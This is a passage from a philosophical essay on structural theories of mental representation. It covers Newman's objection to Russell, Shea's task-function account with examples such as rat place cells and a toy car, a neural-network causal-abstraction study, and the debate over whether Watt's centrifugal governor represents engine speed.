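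The dynamic version owes more to the study of animal learning. *Learning and Representation* (Gallistel, 2008) describes representational theories, in which the brain computes a representation of the world the animal has experienced, and rival associative theories, in which experience merely rewires the brain so that behaviour suits the world better. Gallistel's behavioural evidence includes how animals learn the course of the sun, find their way by a cognitive map, and use dead reckoning, which means keeping track of their position by adding up their own movements, as the network did in the fog. Gallistel and Adam King later defined a representation as a "functioning homomorphism", in which processes in the senses and the brain map facts about the world to symbols, operations on the symbols parallel relations in the world, and the results guide behaviour. In engineering, Conant and Ashby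 had already used homomorphisms in 1970 to define a controller's model of what it controls.

The word "functioning" is important in this definition because Newman had shown decades earlier that a mere homomorphism can be found between almost any two systems.

### Newman's objection

Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we do not perceive. On his view, we can know that some relation gives unperceived events a certain structure, but nothing about the relation or the events themselves. Newman answered that this amounts to almost no knowledge, because any collection of things has any structure we choose, provided that there are enough of them.

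The proof is short. Let $A$ be a set with a relation $R$, and let $B$ be any set with at least as many members. Pair each member of $A$ with a different member of $B$, in any way at all, and call the pairing $h$. Now define a relation $S$ on the chosen members of $B$ by

$$S(b,b') \text{ holds exactly when } R(h^{-1}(b),h^{-1}(b')) \text{ holds}$$

For any $x$ and $y$ in $A$, $S(h(x),h(y))$ then holds exactly when $R(x,y)$ does. So $h$ is an isomorphism from $A$ under $R$ to the chosen members of $B$ under $S$. If $A$ has further relations, we can define a counterpart for each in the same way.

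The proof still works if we shuffle the activations on the road, so that the places at 0, 1, 2 and 4 km have activations of 0.51, 0.10, 0.93 and 0.32. By ordinary subtraction, the two places farthest apart now have the smallest difference, 0.19. But we can define the "gap" between two activations as the number of kilometres between the places that have them. The gap between 0.51 and 0.10 is then 1, the gap between 0.51 and 0.32 is 4, and all six gaps equal the corresponding distances. The cheating is obvious here because subtraction is a natural alternative, but a definition that requires only that some relation $S$ exist does not exclude the gap.

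*Is Structure Not Enough* restates the argument that, on Russell's view, observation can discover only how many things the collection contains. Likewise, a network layer that takes on a thousand different activation vectors would have the structure of any thousand towns, of a family tree with a thousand members, and of a thousand positions in a game of chess. If structure alone fixed content, the layer would represent all of them.

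Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), in *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, met the same difficulty when they looked for a practical test of whether a physical system has representations. The basic method looks for an isomorphism between the system's states and something else. They found this method "quite unconstrained" and illustrated the problem with a speed regulator for steam engines. They concluded that cognitive science had no way to settle by observation whether a given system has representations, which made the dispute over whether minds use internal representations one "for the sake of appearance". This conclusion goes further than Newman's proof, which defeats only tests that leave the choice of relation open.

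### Symmetry and direction

Fixing the relations in advance does not always determine the content. Suppose the four places were evenly spaced, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 km. Reversing the road, so that 0 changes places with 3 and 1 with 2, leaves every distance unchanged. The structure therefore fits equally well whether the lowest activation is matched to one end of the road or the other. This problem does not arise for the places at 0, 1, 2 and 4 km, because their spacing is uneven. Of the 24 ways to assign the four activations to those places, only the original preserves "closer together than".

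Symmetrical structures are common, and some have many symmetries. Newman describes a society of four people in which each knows exactly two others. If each person is drawn as a dot and lines join acquaintances, the drawing is a ring. The first dot can stand for any of the four people, and the dot to its left can stand for either of that person's two acquaintances. These two choices settle everyone else's place, so the ring fits the society in eight ways.

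Adding a further relation, such as "further north than", doesn't break the tie, because "has a higher activation than" and "has a lower activation than" are equally good candidates for its counterpart inside the network. A causal fact would help, for example that being at the northern end produces an activation of 0.10. But causes would then settle part of the content, so the structural theory would have to include part of a rival theory.

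Another objection is that resemblance, like mutual information, is symmetric. If a map is isomorphic to a city, the city is isomorphic to the map, yet the city does not represent the map. Everything is also isomorphic to itself, but hardly anything represents itself. Requiring only a homomorphism does not always solve the problem of symmetry. A mapping that merges many things into one cannot be reversed, but the definition requires only that some homomorphism exist in the other direction, and a constant mapping can supply one. For example, sending every dot on the Underground map to the same ticket hall preserves the relation "is the same as, or connects directly to".

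Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, answers such logical objections by distinguishing content from target. The homomorphism determines only the content, or what a thing could represent, while a causal or intentional mechanism determines the target. The city has no such mechanism directing it at the map. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, also treats shared structure as necessary but not sufficient for successful representation. He considers representing an action that also requires a user, a context and a target.

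Separating content from target also allows for error. If the walker stands at 2 km and the unit has an activation of 0.93, its content is "at 4 km", which is wrong by 2 km. This works because the unit's map is accurate as a whole and only its present state is wrong. A map that is wrong throughout is harder to count as a misrepresentation. If representing the road requires a homomorphism to it, a badly distorted map doesn't represent the road at all. If a weaker match is enough, the distorted map does represent the road, but so do many other things. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, reject Bartels's claim that a suitably weakened homomorphism can account for misrepresentation.

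### A neural-network counterpart

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trick very similar to Newman's, choosing the relation after the fact, works even in a trained network, where researchers can intervene and watch what happens. The paper examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers look for a match between the steps of the algorithm and parts of the network's activations, then check whether interventions on both have the same effect.

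One of their tasks shows how the check works. The input consists of four short lists of numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and the correct output is "true" if the pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_3,x_4)$ are both equal or both unequal. A simple algorithm computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal" and then compares the results. To find "left pair equal" in a layer of the network, the researchers use an alignment map $\phi$. It turns the activation vector into an equally long list of new coordinates and is fully reversible. They assign some of these coordinates to the left pair. Then they

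- run the network on one input, where both pairs are equal, and on another, where the left pair is unequal;
- copy the left-pair coordinates of the second run into the first;
- turn the coordinates back into an activation vector with $\phi^{-1}$, and let the later layers finish the computation.

After the same swap, the algorithm would compare "unequal" with "equal" and output "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

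Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ may be any reversible map, then under five assumptions every algorithm for the task matches every network perfectly. The set of inputs must be countable, which is true of finite text strings and digital images. Different inputs must produce different activation vectors in every layer. Every layer must have, for each possible output, some activation vector that produces it. The network needs enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. The network must also solve the task.

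The proof relies on how much information a single real number can hold. The inputs are countable, so only countably many activation vectors arise in a layer, but a real number has uncountably many possible values. The map $\phi$ can therefore encode the whole activation vector in each of its coordinates. The coordinate that stands for "left pair equal" then contains that fact, along with everything else about the input. A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs into a combination that no unmodified run produces. $\phi^{-1}$ must map this combination to some activation vector, and nothing yet determines which, so one can choose an unused vector that makes the later layers output what the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many such vectors, so they never run out. This construction builds the right answers into $\phi^{-1}$, much as the distances were in the "gap" between shuffled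 activations.

Such a map is useless for understanding a network. The theorem does not imply that anyone could find it by training, and real computers round their numbers, so the experiments are more worrying than the proof. On the task with the two pairs, a network with random weights reached an accuracy of over 80 per cent with the most complex map. The result was stronger on a language task, in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model must supply "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which identifies the giver. Of four sizes of Pythia language model, from 31 million parameters upwards, only those with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. Yet with a non-linear $\phi$ the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes perfectly.

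These random models cannot do the task, so they break the theorem's last assumption, but the match still appears. This is probably because a random network keeps most of the information in its input, and the researchers trained $\phi$ on a million interventions, enough for it to learn the task itself. A third algorithm for the two-pairs task, which stores only $x_1$ and works out the rest in one step, stayed near 50 per cent with every map. But when Sutter and colleagues cut the training data from 1,280,000 swaps to 1,000, the map fitted more than 99 per cent of them. A perfect map may well exist for the full set too, but their $\phi$ seems to have been too small to learn it.

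### Restricting which relations count

The obvious reply to Newman is that the "gap" between shuffled activations is not a real relation. Newman considered this kind of reply himself. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, like a relation defined by listing pairs. Excluding such relations does not help much, because once the things have names it is easy to find a real relation with the same pattern. For example, "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links $a$ to each of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and links no other pair among them, and it is not just a list. The defender then has to say that some relations are important and others trivial. Russell has no basis for such a ranking, because on his account we know nothing of the relations except which things they connect. Newman concluded that Russell must allow us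 direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as the causal proximity of events.

Researchers who study networks are in a much better position than Russell was, because they know every activation and every weight. They can choose the inner relation before looking, for instance the difference between two activations, which makes it possible for the test to fail. On the road, 23 of the 24 ways to distribute the four activations fail. But in a layer of 1,000 units that each had these four activations in random order, about 42 would pass by chance, so four places are too few. With ten places on a road, an arrangement can preserve "closer together than" only if the activations always rise or always fall along it, so at most two of the 3,628,800 possible orders pass.

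Researchers must still choose among relations that are all real. Take the activation vectors $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(1,1)$. By ordinary distance, $(1,0)$ is closer to $(1,1)$, at 1, than to $(3,0)$, at 2. But the angle between $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ is zero, while $(1,1)$ is 45 degrees from both. A researcher who tries distance, angle and a few dozen other measures, and reports whichever matches the world best, is again choosing $S$ after the fact. Looking at how the next layer uses the vectors would help. If it rescales every vector to the same length before doing anything else, differences in length have no effect, and angle is the relation to study. This is the start of a third reply, that a match counts only if the system exploits it.

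### Restricting how complex the map may be

Sutter and colleagues' result suggests a different restriction, which is to require $\phi$ to be linear. In their experiments, the networks' own later layers determined the effect of each swap, so the researchers had not invented a convenient relation, but they were free to choose $\phi$. If $\phi$ has to be linear, the proof no longer works, and the results look much more sensible. Linear maps come close to a perfect match on the language task only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly follows the model's own. An eight-layer non-linear map is almost perfect throughout training, even though the model only begins to learn the task at around step 3,000.

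A simple map can apply beyond the cases used to find it. A table with four entries fits any four activations on the road, but it has no entry for the place at 3 km. The formula $0.10 + 0.21w$ has only two adjustable numbers and predicts an activation of 0.73 there, which we can check. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar check by training $\phi$ on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with another. For the random 410-million-parameter model, even complex maps failed this test. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one was reasonably accurate. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, although it comes from one layer of one size of model. It also suggests that a map's complexity matters less than whether it works on new cases.

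A limit on complexity still needs a justification, and the case for requiring linear maps is not very strong. Networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no general reason why they should store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix. Some researchers count such shapes as linear in a broader sense because they occupy a few directions in activation space, but other findings are harder to reconcile with even this broader sense. A strict limit may therefore miss structure in the network, while a loose one may find structure that exists only in the map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to choose between the two risks. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that these maps had also learned part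 of the task. Some years earlier, researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe can be before it learns the task itself, and they never settled it.

Simplicity also depends on how one describes the world. The unit on the road is linear in kilometres, but if the road gets steeper, the unit will not be linear in walking time. A unit that is linear in walking time will then look complicated to someone who measures kilometres. Requiring the map to be simple therefore favours whichever description the researcher started with.

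The tree stump would pass both restrictions, even though the tree makes no use of its rings. "Has more rings than" is a real relation, and the map from years to rings is very simple and predicts new stumps well.

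## What it means for a system to use a correspondence

One way to exclude cases like the tree's rings is to require, as William Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) does, that a representation do something for the system that contains it. The opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares inner representations with the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, a turning sphere kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus kept the spheres even though the Earth turned in his system and the stars no longer needed anything to hold them. Ramsey thinks something similar happened when researchers took the word "representation" from theories of the mind as a symbol-processing computer and applied it to neural networks. Any mechanical system has parts that go into certain states in response to certain inputs. On one popular definition,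 those states represent the inputs, so it has become almost impossible to state a theory without representations. A theory should therefore explain what job a state does as a representation, beyond having causes and effects. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

A toy car shows how a mechanism could do the job of a map with nobody reading it. In Ramsey's version, a rudder runs in a groove with the same shape as the bend in the road, and steers the car round it. The idea goes back to Robert Cummins. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) analyses his 1996 version in detail. In that version, the car carries a card with a pin sitting in a slot. As the car moves, cog wheels on its rear axle pull the card past the pin. Where the slot lies to the right of centre, the pin steers the car to the right. The car has no sensors for the walls of the track, so it gets through only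 if the slot matches the bends and the pin starts in the right place.

### Task functions

We need a standard for the car's success that doesn't depend on what its parts represent, or the account would be circular. Shea defines success in terms of task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly and does so because of the right kind of history or a designer's intention.

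A system produces an outcome "robustly" if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A squirrel on its way to a bird feeder may lose its balance, recover, get past the "squirrel-proof" collar and still reach the nuts. A ball that shakes all the time doesn't reach the bottom of a shallow crater robustly, even though it gets there from many starting points, because it shakes in the same way whatever its circumstances.

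Three processes can supply the history:

- Natural selection. Frogs catch flies today partly because catching flies helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
- Learning from feedback. A child claps because clapping has made a parent smile, and making the parent smile becomes a task function whatever evolution favoured. (Training gives networks a similar history.)
- Persistence. A bacterium that detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Getting away in the past has helped to keep that same bacterium alive.

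In each case, the past effects of an outcome help explain why the system still produces it. Shea keeps to these three because a more general formula would count too many things as functions. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function of doing whatever explains why it is there. By that definition, a stone on a river bed would have the function of holding a larger stone in place above it, if doing so keeps the smaller stone there. A leaking gas hose would have the function of poisoning anyone who comes near, if that is why nobody mends it. Shea also does not define functions by future benefits, because almost any behaviour would turn out well in some circumstances, and a benefit that has not happened yet cannot explain why the behaviour occurs now.

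Shea's simplest example is a machine that moves along a line and recharges at a power source, say at 5 metres. One register holds the machine's position, $r$, another holds the target, $t = 5$, and the machine moves until $t - r = 0$. Recharging at 5 metres has kept the machine running, so reaching that point is a task function. If a fault makes $r$ one metre too high, the machine stops at 4 metres, and the error in $r$ explains this failure.

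### Sensitivity and relevance to success

On Shea's account, a correspondence gives content to a set of internal states if it meets two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the states. The match between that relation and one in the world must also help explain how the system performs its task functions. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls these conditions causal sensitivity and success relevance.

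Slight differences in hue between neurons fail the test of sensitivity. We could pair the neurons in someone's brain with nearby objects so that darker neurons always went with heavier objects. But as Shea argued in 2014, it is highly implausible that any brain process takes a difference in hue as its input, so the hues do not represent the weights.

Sensitivity must also be systematic. If the relation is the delay between two neurons' firing, delays of 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds should have effects that vary in a regular way. The relation must exist independently of how later stages respond. Suppose a later stage looks up each activation in a table and produces the listed reaction. We could call two activations "close" whenever the table lists similar reactions for them, but this closeness would be as artificial as the "gap" between shuffled activations on the road.

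Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and we can order the calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to that call alone, without comparing it with the others, so the order represents nothing. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, notes that "using a structure" can mean two things. A system may use single states, each of which occurs at the right time because of the correspondence, or it may use the relations between states. A traveller going from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe uses the distances between the dots as well as the match between dots and cities. Shea requires the use of relations. Several critics argue that if using single states were enough, simple detectors would also count as structural representations.

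Williams illustrates the failure of success relevance with a frog. By chance, the distances between patterns of activity in its brain might match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Later processing may well be sensitive to the distances between the patterns, but the patterns don't represent the asteroids, because the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

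### Changing the match

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) use interventions to explain how a system's success is linked to the match between its inner structure and its target. They adopt a theory of causation on which one variable causes another if some suitable way of changing the first would change the second. Here the first variable is how close the match is, and the second is how successful the system is. Making the match better or worse should therefore change the system's success.

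The match between the slot and the track can be treated as a cause because it explains the car's success, which the slot's shape alone does not. Suppose there are two cards, one for a left bend and one for a right bend, and a matching track for each. The shape of the card's slot moves the wheels and so determines which way the car turns, but whether the car gets through depends on the combination of card and track. Either card works on its own track and sends the car into the wall on the other, so swapping the tracks turns success into failure without any change to the car.

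In this test, a badly cut slot may jam the pin and make the car fail for a reason unrelated to the match. The experimenter can check for this by trying the card on a track that fits it. Small changes to the slot may also have no effect. If one centimetre on the card stands for one metre of track, a bend cut 0.1 cm too far along makes the car turn 10 cm late, which does no harm if there are 20 cm to spare. The experimenter then needs larger changes or a finer measure of success, such as the car's distance from the wall.

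Shea uses a similar test to choose between possible contents. In a 2016 experiment, Constantinescu and colleagues had people learn to transform one bird silhouette into another by changing the lengths of its legs and neck. Distances between patterns of brain activity corresponded to distances in the two-dimensional space of leg and neck lengths and, less well, to differences in leg length alone. Shea asks which match would help people most if it became more accurate. A better match to leg length would help somewhat, but a better match to both lengths would help more, so the two-dimensional space is the better candidate for the content. This is a judgement about what would happen, because the experiment recorded the patterns without altering them.

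### Place cells and route planning

Shea's main example comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in a particular location. Together the cells accurately indicate where the rat is, but this alone does not make them a map. The relation that matters is co-activation, meaning that cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. The cells' physical arrangement in the tissue does not follow the arrangement of the places.

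While a rat rests, its current location stops driving the cells, and they fire in sequences that trace out routes. Some of these sequences replay journeys the rat has made. Others come before a journey and lead to a place where the rat has found or seen food. Shea suggests that the rat uses them to choose a short route. In a simplified version, if one sequence reaches the food in five steps and another in eight, the rat takes the five-step route.

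If rats choose routes by comparing sequences of place cell activity, the place cells meet both conditions. The choice of route is sensitive to co-activation, and it tends to be a good choice because co-activation matches closeness in space. Reaching the food is a task function, since past rewards have reinforced it and eating has kept the rat alive. The recordings show only that the sequences occur and fit the routes. The comparison is a hypothesis, although several computational models show how a network of place cells could find short routes.

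The example also shows why the match must explain success directly. Suppose co-activation happened to match differences in brightness even more closely than distance. The match with brightness could explain the rat's short routes only because brightness correlated with distance, so co-activation would still represent distance.

Each cell's firing correlates with a place, but Shea argues that this correlation doesn't fully explain what the cells represent. He imagines a new cell that responds to no location but has co-activation links with the other cells. Those links would give it a place on the map, just as an unlabelled dot on a paper map stands for a particular spot because of its distances from the other dots.

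### Errors in part of a map

A map can guide action well and still contain mistakes. Suppose a certain delay between two place cells corresponds to 10 cm throughout a rat's map, and this correspondence explains how the rat finds its way. The cells for two places, A and B, fire with that delay, but A and B are really 60 cm apart. The delay still represents 10 cm, so the map is wrong about this pair. The error can also explain a poor choice. A route through A and B is 200 cm long but only 150 cm on the map, so the rat takes it over a 180 cm route.

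This partly answers the earlier objection that a distorted map either fails to represent its target or matches too many other things. The correspondence that explains the system's success as a whole gives each part its content, and each part can then be right or wrong. That correspondence doesn't have to be exact, or even the most accurate one available. An example that doesn't involve a map is that many prey animals bolt at noises, though usually no predator is there. Their state of alarm correlates much better with noises than with predators, so by a criterion based on mutual information it would represent noises. But bolting helps the animal only when there is a predator, so on Shea's account the state represents a predator and is often wrong.

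Some errors do not count as misrepresentation on Shea's account. A map so bad that it explains no success has no content that could be wrong. If every distance on the map is 20 per cent too short, the rat will still pick the shortest route, and we could equally well say that the map is accurate but uses a different scale. Shea accepts that several correspondences may explain success equally well, and that the content is then indeterminate between them.

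### Whether success presupposes content

An account that explains content in terms of success would be circular if success already involved content. Shea's definitions avoid this because they refer to outcomes, inputs, external conditions, history and whether processing is sensitive to a relation, but never to what anything represents. They are harder to apply when a system's outputs are sentences, because describing an output as a true answer already attributes content to it.

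The accuracy of a representation can help explain success even if content is by definition whatever explains success. This is because the content depends mainly on past episodes, and the present one may succeed or fail. The delay between the cells for A and B represents 10 cm because of how the map has worked across many journeys. Whether A and B really are 10 cm apart is a further fact, and it helps explain whether today's journey succeeds.

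The philosopher Robert Rupert proposes instead that the outcomes that need explaining are those that differ from the null hypothesis, or roughly from what chance would produce. In a reply to critics of his book, Shea defends task functions on the grounds that processes such as learning favour robust outcomes, and that internal computations over exploitable relations are a good way to achieve them. Relying on chance alone has a further problem, because the behaviour of a robot that always grasps 15 degrees to the right of a cup also differs from chance, and it would be strange to call that success.

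### A duplicate with no history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a macaque. The duplicate reaches for grapes as skilfully as the original, and scrambling its inner maps would impair its performance just as much. But it has no history of selection, learning or survival, so by Shea's definition it has no task functions yet and represents nothing. This seems to many philosophers like a good reason to reject any theory that makes content depend on history.

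Shea accepts the consequence for simple systems. He imagines a second swamp macaque that reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of every grape. If robustness were enough for success, this animal would be succeeding each time it missed. A duplicate that reliably picked poisonous berries would also be succeeding, until the berries killed it. Shea argues that without a history, nothing makes one of these outcomes a success and another a failure. A swamp macaque would not lack a history for long, since it would begin to acquire one by eating a few grapes. He also leaves open whether a human duplicate would have conscious thoughts from the start, because his theory covers only simpler, unconscious processes.

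Ruth Millikan defends the role of history differently. She argues that a species is a historical kind and that a swamp creature, even one that duplicates a human, does not belong to ours, so what is true of humans need not be true of it. Shea finds this incomplete. The swamp creature would still obey the law of gravity, so Millikan has to explain why content should depend on ancestry when falling does not. Shea's own explanation is that selection, learning and survival tend to produce robust behaviour through inner states that exploit relations to the world. Representations are so useful in explanations because these features occur together, and the swamp creature lacks the history.

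This is a better argument for using history to define success than for denying that the duplicate has a map. If we stipulate that getting grapes is success, we can explain the duplicate's behavior in the same way as the original's. On Shea's account, though, two networks with identical weights could differ in content if training produced one and an improbable accident produced the other. Nobody could detect this difference by examining their activations. The difference doesn't arise for an ordinary copy of a trained network, because training explains why the copy has its weights.

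### One structure, several tasks

Because the account makes content depend on the task, a structure with several uses may have several contents. Suppose two parts of the walker's network read the unit whose activation rises by 0.21 per kilometre. One part uses it to find the nearest hut, and the other uses it to estimate whether the walker will arrive before dark. At 5 km an hour on level ground, 4 km takes 48 minutes, and the unit serves both purposes. On a new, steeper path where 4 km takes an hour, the same activation still represents the distance correctly but misrepresents the time.

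Christopher Peacocke raised a harder case in 1993. A creature treats a predator 30 feet away as if it were only 20 feet away, and survives more often because it runs faster. He used the case to argue that a false representation can be good for its owner. But if the state is only for fleeing, Shea's account implies that it represents 30 feet and is correct. If the creature also aims stones at 20 feet in response to the same state, that use would support the content "20 feet". Shea doubts that both habits would evolve together, but he allows that a state with two uses, each with its own history, can have two conflicting contents. What a structure shared by many parts of a network represents may therefore depend on the task.

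New uses can also create content. Shea describes a group of neurons that happens to fire in a repeating cycle of ten steps. The cycle accidentally matches ten stages in a plant's life, and countless other things. If an animal began to use the time between steps to work out the time between stages, and this helped it perform a task function, the cycle would come to represent the plant's life.

### Correspondences that check one another

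A stricter view is that a system must both benefit from a match and be able to respond when the match fails. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, require a representational mechanism to refer to a target, identify some of its characteristics and evaluate the information it has about them. They contrast such mechanisms with a typewriter, which responds to every keystroke but is unaffected by whether the typed sentence is true. They propose that several correspondences operate at once over the same internal states, and that the mechanism can compare them.

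They build on a formal notion called an infomorphism, which connects two ways of classifying things. Take a program that reads typed pages. One classification, $A$, sorts ink marks by shape, and the other, $B$, sorts stored characters by letter. A function $f^{\wedge}$ takes each shape to a letter, and $f^{\vee}$ takes each stored character $b$ back to the ink mark it came from. The two classifications fit together if, for every character $b$ and shape $a$,

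$$f^{\vee}(b) \models_A a \iff b \models_B f^{\wedge}(a)$$

where $\models$ means "is of the type". For example, the ink mark is E-shaped if and only if the stored character is an E. Mamak and Miłkowski relax this to an "infocorrespondence", which allows membership in a type to come in degrees and requires the condition to hold for only some characters and shapes. This suits messy systems such as brains, but it is so easy to satisfy that the triviality problem returns unless the mechanism's own comparisons do most of the work.

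The walker's network could make such a comparison if it had a second set of units that responded to landmarks. The step-counting unit might have an activation of 0.73, which corresponds to 3 km, while the landmark units indicate 2 km. If the network detected the conflict and checked again before choosing a turning, it would be responding to a possible error, much like the circuit in which "tasting" without "salty" inhibits the salt unit. The toy car cannot do this, because nothing in it registers a mismatch even when it hits the wall. By Mamak and Miłkowski's standard the car has no representational mechanism, though on Shea's account the spacing along its card can represent distances on the track.

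Consistency between sources is limited evidence that they are accurate. A conflict shows that at least one source is wrong but not which one, and sources that agree may share a mistake. For example, if the network had learned its landmarks by counting steps with a faulty counter, both sets of units would give the same wrong distance.

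## Whether the steam-engine governor represents engine speed

Unlike the toy car, which gets round its track without sensing it, a control loop senses what it acts on. Philosophers have argued for about thirty years over whether the sensing part of one very simple loop, the centrifugal governor, represents anything. James Watt adapted the governor from windmills to steady the speed of steam engines. Tim van Gelder made the example famous in a 1995 article, "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", which argued that the governor controls an engine without representing anything and that minds may work in a similar way. The governor does its job well, so if it has no representations, controlling something does not require representing it.

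### The arms, the valve and the equation

A steam engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another loom and speeds up when someone disconnects one. To keep the speed steady, the engine needs more steam when it slows and less when it speeds up. In Watt's governor, the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outward and upward. As the arms rise, they move a sleeve, and a linkage from the sleeve partly closes the valve on the steam pipe. The engine then gets less steam and slows down, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

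The arms behave like a pendulum that hangs from a turning hinge. If $\theta$ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, then

$$\theta'' = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\theta'$$

Here $\theta'$ is how fast the angle is changing, and $\theta''$ is how fast $\theta'$ is changing. The engine's speed is $\omega$, and $n$ is a gearing constant, so the spindle turns at $n\omega$. Of the other constants, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arm, and $r$ is the friction at the hinges. The first term is the outward push from the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which slows any movement of the arms.

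Once the arms have settled, $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ are both zero. Unless the arms hang straight down, we can then divide by $\sin\theta$ and get

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l(n\omega)^2}$$

For arms half a metre long, $g/l$ is 19.62, which gives these angles:

| Spindle speed (radians per second) | $(n\omega)^2$ | $\cos\theta$ | Arm angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.785 | 38.3° |
| 5.5 | 30.25 | 0.649 | 49.6° |
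| 6 | 36 | 0.545 | 57.0° |

These speeds are about 48, 53 and 57 turns a minute. A faster spindle goes with a wider angle, so the angles preserve the order of the speeds but not their spacing. The first increase of 0.5 radians per second raises the arms by about 11 degrees and the second by only 7. Below about 4.4 radians per second, the formula has no solution because it would need a cosine greater than 1, and the arms hang down. An engine that is barely turning therefore has the same arm angle as one at half its working speed.

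### Van Gelder's case against representation

Van Gelder defines a representation as a state that stands in for some further state of affairs, under some general scheme, and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it. He contrasts Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the required change in pressure and the valve adjustment, makes the adjustment and starts again. This device has an internal symbol for the speed, which its later steps use. Watt's governor has no separate steps and nothing that looks like a symbol.

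Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), sets out four arguments that van Gelder gives against the obvious reply that the governor's arm angle represents engine speed. One is that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so calling the angle a representation seems to explain nothing. Another is that a correlation between angle and speed is not enough for the angle to represent the speed, which almost everyone in the debate accepts.

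Van Gelder also denies that the arm angle correlates well with the engine speed, because the two match only at equilibrium. Suppose the spindle has been turning steadily at 5 radians per second and suddenly speeds up to 6. For an instant the arms are still at 38 degrees, the angle for a speed of 5. They then swing up towards 57 degrees, and if there is little friction they overshoot and swing back. All this time the valve is responding to an angle that doesn't match the speed. A heavy flywheel speeds up gradually, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

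Van Gelder considers his last argument the deepest. The engine's speed changes the angle of the arms, the angle changes the flow of steam, and the steam changes the speed, so angle and speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". He thinks this relation is too subtle for the concept of representation, in which one thing merely stands for another, and that we need the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how quantities change together over time.

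### Bechtel's reply

Bechtel argues that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the engine's speed, whether or not engineers use the word "representation". He divides the system into three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure and the resistance of the load determine how fast the flywheel turns. The spindle's rotation determines the angle of the arms through centrifugal force. The angle determines the valve opening through a mechanical linkage. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve directly, so Watt inserted the arms to encode the speed in a form that the linkage could use. We could not explain why the arms are there without mentioning this role.

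Intervening on the arm angle supports the claim that the valve uses it. If someone lifts the arms to 57 degrees while the spindle is turning at 5.5, the valve closes further and the engine slows down, even though its speed was already correct. An error in the angle can also explain why the governor fails to control the engine. If rust holds the arms at 50 degrees while the spindle speeds up to 6, the valve stays too far open and the engine keeps running too fast.

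Bechtel answers the argument about lag by saying that representations can be wrong. He borrows Ruth Millikan's example of an instrument designed to detect radiation leaks. If no leak ever happened, all its alarms would be false, but they would still be about radiation leaks. In the same way, an arm angle that is slightly out of date could still represent the engine's speed. He also sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something it helps to change. For example, a driver who glances at the speedometer and brakes changes the speed that the needle shows.

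*Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* (2018) also finds the rejection of representation too hasty, because it relies so heavily on intuitions about simple systems like the governor. The paper recommends a different model for the mind, the MONIAC, a computer that uses flowing water to simulate an economy. Its water levels change continuously and affect one another, but they also represent sums of money, so continuous interaction among a system's parts is compatible with representation. The example doesn't fully answer van Gelder, though, because the MONIAC's water has no effect on the economy it represents, while the governor's arms do affect the engine.

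Bechtel and van Gelder agree that representing means standing in for something, but not on what standing in requires. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, thinks they most likely disagree because they were using different notions of representation. William Ramsey's book, which Tonneau discusses, contains an example that is a problem for Bechtel. A gun's firing pin links the pull of the trigger to the shot, and the gun's designer put it there for that purpose, but it doesn't represent anything. Bechtel could reply that the governor's arms have a range of positions that correspond to a range of speeds, while the pin either strikes or doesn't. But a bicycle's brake cable also has a range of positions. It moves further the harder the rider squeezes the lever, which makes the brakes grip more firmly, but few people would say that the cable represents the squeeze.

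The order of the angles doesn't settle whether the angle represents the speed either. Like the monkey that hears one alarm call, the valve responds only to the present angle, not to its relation to other angles, so the order fails Shea's test of sensitivity. Shea also allows content to come from correlations that a system exploits, so the angle might still represent the speed, but as a detector does rather than a map.

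### Recovering the speed from a moving arm

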